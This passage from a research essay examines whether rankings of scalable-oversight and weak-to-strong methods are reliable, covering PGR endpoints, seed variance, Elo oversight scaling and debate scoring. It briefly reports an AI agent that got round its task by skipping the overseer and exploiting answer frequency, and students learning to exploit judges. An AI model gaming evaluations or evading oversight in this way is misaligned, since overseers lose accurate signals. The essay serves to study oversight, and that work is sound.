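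A simple way to check a ranking is to repeat the whole comparison with new seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) did this for four variants of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for interpreting a language model's internal activations, using 34 metrics and three seeds. On nine metrics, each seed produced a different winner, which would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random. On another nine, the same variant won all three times, which would happen only about 6% of the time by chance. At least some of those last nine rankings probably reflect a real difference, although metrics that measure similar things aren't independent evidence.

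### What counts as zero

PGR also depends on which scores researchers treat as 0 and 1. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training takes the student trained without a critic as zero, whereas Burns and colleagues' definition would use the overseer. The table gives both versions:

| | Peak accuracy | PGR, zero at the no-critic baseline | PGR, zero at the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
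| Judge solving alone | 66.70% | −127% | 0% |
| Student without a critic | 72.63% | 0% | 56% |
| Student with a critic | 74.74% | 45% | 76% |
| Student trained on known answers | 77.30% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions are correct, but they answer different questions. The 45% is the share of the baseline's remaining shortfall that the critic removed. The 76% is how far the student got from the judge's level to the level it reached with known answers, and most of that progress happened without a critic. Anyone who compared the 45% with a PGR from a weak-to-strong paper would be comparing two different quantities. (Even the judge's 66.7% is an imperfect zero, because it measures how well the judge solves problems, whereas the student learned from its verdicts on solutions.)

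A small gap between the endpoints makes PGR unstable. Kenton and colleagues had only one run on known answers. A peak one point higher in that run would have changed the 45% to 37%, and a peak one point lower would have changed it to 57%. With PGR's zero set at the judge, the same changes would move debate's 76% only to 69% or 84%.

Changing the endpoints on a single task never changes the order of the methods, but it can do so when researchers average PGR over several tasks. In this example, the overseer is right on 70% of the items in both tasks:

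| | True-label ceiling | Method A (PGR) | Method B (PGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | 80% (0.50) | 78% (0.40) |
| Task 2 | 72% | 70.5% (0.25) | 71% (0.50) |
| Average | 81% | 75.25% (0.375) | 74.5% (0.45) |

Method A has the higher average accuracy, but method B has the higher average PGR. B leads on PGR because it scored half a point higher on the second task, where the gap is so small that half a point changes PGR by 0.25. Calculating PGR from the average accuracies instead gives 0.48 for A and 0.41 for B. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) averages the raw scores first because PGR can become arbitrarily large when the endpoints are close together.

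Some studies also train a student directly on the correct labels that taught the overseer the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares this student's errors with those of the student trained on weak labels, using a measure it calls the outperforming ratio. A ratio below 1 means training directly on the correct labels works better. If direct training reached 74% in the example at the start of this section, it would beat every method limited to 72%, however those methods ranked.

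### Luck, or a good guess about the dataset

A ranking at the information limit can be statistically solid and still be weak evidence of which method is better. In Li and Cai's example, there are two supervisors and two possible truths, the plus world and the minus world. One method gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8, and the other gives it 3/8. The first method's error is 2 in the plus world and 3 in the minus world, while the second's is 3 in the plus world and 2 in the minus world.

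An experiment in the plus world would rank the 5/8 method first with every seed and any reasonably large test set. But nothing in the supervisors' predictions favors 5/8 over 3/8. The method wins because its built-in assumption happens to be true of this dataset. On a dataset from the minus world, it would lose by the same margin. If the researchers chose 5/8 because it had the best test score, the information came from the test answers, not from the supervisors.

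Real methods have assumptions too. A method that relies on confident labels assumes that the overseer is more reliable when it is confident, and one that lets the student's answers override the overseer's labels assumes that the student can already do the task. These assumptions are often reasonable, and a method that uses them well can overcome a method limit. But they may not hold for another overseer, student or task, in which case the ranking may not hold either.

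The confidence loss, for example, helped the largest student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments but not the smaller ones. EleutherAI tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on 21 language datasets with other models, and only a version of this loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Adding a rebuttal to Kenton and colleagues' debates helped with a weakened judge but not with the normal one, so the ranking of debate with and without a rebuttal depended on the judge.

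Wen and colleagues' agents found some patterns that had nothing to do with the overseer. On the math test bed, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Anthropic reports that the agent then skipped the overseer and had the student pick that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry, but the test set of harder problems would not have exposed it, because high-scoring methods that relied on such patterns also worked there. A completely different dataset is a better test, and one of the agents' two best methods failed that test when the researchers moved the method from chat to code.

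Nearly equal scores do not prove that an experiment has reached an information limit, because the methods may all share a weakness, as Wen and colleagues' hand-tuned baselines did.

### Ratings for overseers

Instead of ranking methods, researchers can measure how oversight changes as the models become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles against one another and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

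P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in the game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They propose a curve with three parts. It is flat for models with too little general ability to play the game at all, rises in a straight line as ability increases, and is flat again once models play as well as the game allows. All three parts appeared in a simple game of counting to 21, where the strongest models found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

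Two judges on the same flat part have the same true rating, so any ranking between them is noise. Comparing protocols is also likely to be uninformative if the judge cannot follow any of them or gets nearly everything right without help.

But comparing methods may not be worthwhile even where the curve rises. At an information limit, a better overseer would raise the score by providing a better signal, while a better method would not raise it, so an information limit could produce a steep curve. A flat curve is also ambiguous. In debates about BoolQ passages, the ratings of judges and debaters hardly changed with general ability. The judges could not read the passages, so the debates may not have conveyed enough to them, but the experiment had only 20 questions from each dataset and could easily have missed a moderate slope.

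Comparing success rates across oversight methods also requires accounting for how often each would succeed by chance. Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, if trusted models could oversee slightly stronger ones in a chain. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. They point out that a debate judge who picks a side at random already succeeds half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Elo ratings don't solve this, because they only compare players within one game and don't measure how close any of them is to the best possible result.

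### Does the judge reward the truth?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against comparing mechanisms by the judge's accuracy, because a judge that accepts whatever answer a usually truthful model chooses to defend will score well without any real oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, comes from running a protocol twice on each question, with the model arguing for the true answer once and the false answer once:

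agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model defends it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model defends that one. The score is the difference between their natural logs, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero.

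In their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)) and has a maximum of 2. Like J in Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy rewards, it measures whether telling the truth is advantageous.

They tested four kinds of protocol on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
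|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge with no help | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The low scores for consultancy clearly show that talking with a consultant made this judge much easier to mislead. The differences among the other protocols are harder to interpret. If the unaided judge's probability for the right answer varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score would have a standard error of about 0.12, so debate's lead of 0.13 to 0.19 could be partly luck. The order of the four versions of debate is almost certainly meaningless, and Sudhir and colleagues report no significant effect from the number of turns.

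The agent score difference corrects a real fault in judge accuracy, but its scores can still be compressed. If nothing in the transcripts would help the judge tell a true answer from a false one, p(true) and p(false) will be about equal under every protocol that relies on those transcripts, and the scores will cluster around zero. If the judge can tell them apart on only some questions, the scores will cluster around a higher, unknown value. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to adjust for protocols that give the judge different amounts of information. A high score for debate on a hidden-evidence task could mean that debate exposes lies, or only that the judge saw more of the text.

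### What can still differ at the limit

When two methods have reached the same limit on accuracy, one can still be better than the other, most simply because it costs less. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, a single critique led to nearly the same verdicts as a full debate for about a third of the price, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Calibration, or how well a student's confidence matches its accuracy, can matter even more. Suppose two students are both right 71% of the time, so they tie in a ranking by accuracy. One is equally confident in every answer, while the other is right on 95% of the half it is more confident about and on 47% of the rest. If experts can correct half of the answers, they have to choose at random for the first student, which brings final accuracy to 85.5%. For the second student, they can correct the less confident half and reach 97.5%.

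Worst-case comparisons are meaningful when the signal is the limit because they do not depend on which possible truth the dataset happens to contain. In Li and Cai's example, each uneven method can have an error of 3, so an even split, at 2.25, is the safer choice whichever world turns out to be real. Sudhir and colleagues similarly suggest looking at a protocol's worst agent score differences, because one piece of dangerous code that gets past the judge could do more harm than many small mistakes.

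Methods can also differ in how long they withstand exploitation. Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to help the same judge. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and in the other, the student had to write its solution in short numbered steps. The student learned to exploit the pairwise judge faster than the ordinary one. The numbered steps led to a lower peak in accuracy and eventually a steeper decline. A comparison at one early point in training could have missed these differences.

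These comparisons also need adequate evidence. Worst cases are especially hard to measure because they are rare. A method that resists exploitation by one student may also fail against a stronger one.

### What a paper should report

Readers can recalculate PGR with different endpoints only if a paper gives the raw accuracies of the overseer, every method and the student trained on correct labels. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard errors, and the paired differences between models with their confidence intervals. Papers should also give the number of training runs per method and how much the results vary between runs. If the researchers chose among seeds, settings or methods, readers need to know how many they tried and whether the final score comes from data that wasn't used to choose.

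Suppose a student trained with method B scores 72% and one trained with method A scores 71% on the same 1,000 items, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. Their PGRs would be 0.10 and 0.05, which makes B look twice as good. But the paired difference is one point, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 3 points, so we can't tell from this experiment which student is better. With 10,000 items and the same results, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points. We could then conclude that B's student is better on this task, and several more training runs could show whether method B is also better.

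A paper should also give its best evidence about the attainable ceiling, such as a readout or the results of the same methods on labels with random errors. If this evidence suggests a ceiling of about 72%, a PGR of 0.10 means the method has used nearly all of the available signal, and the next experiment should try to improve the signal. If it suggests 86%, the same PGR means all the methods tested so far leave most of the signal unused. Repeating the comparison with a second overseer and a different dataset would show whether the ranking holds for more than one set of mistakes.
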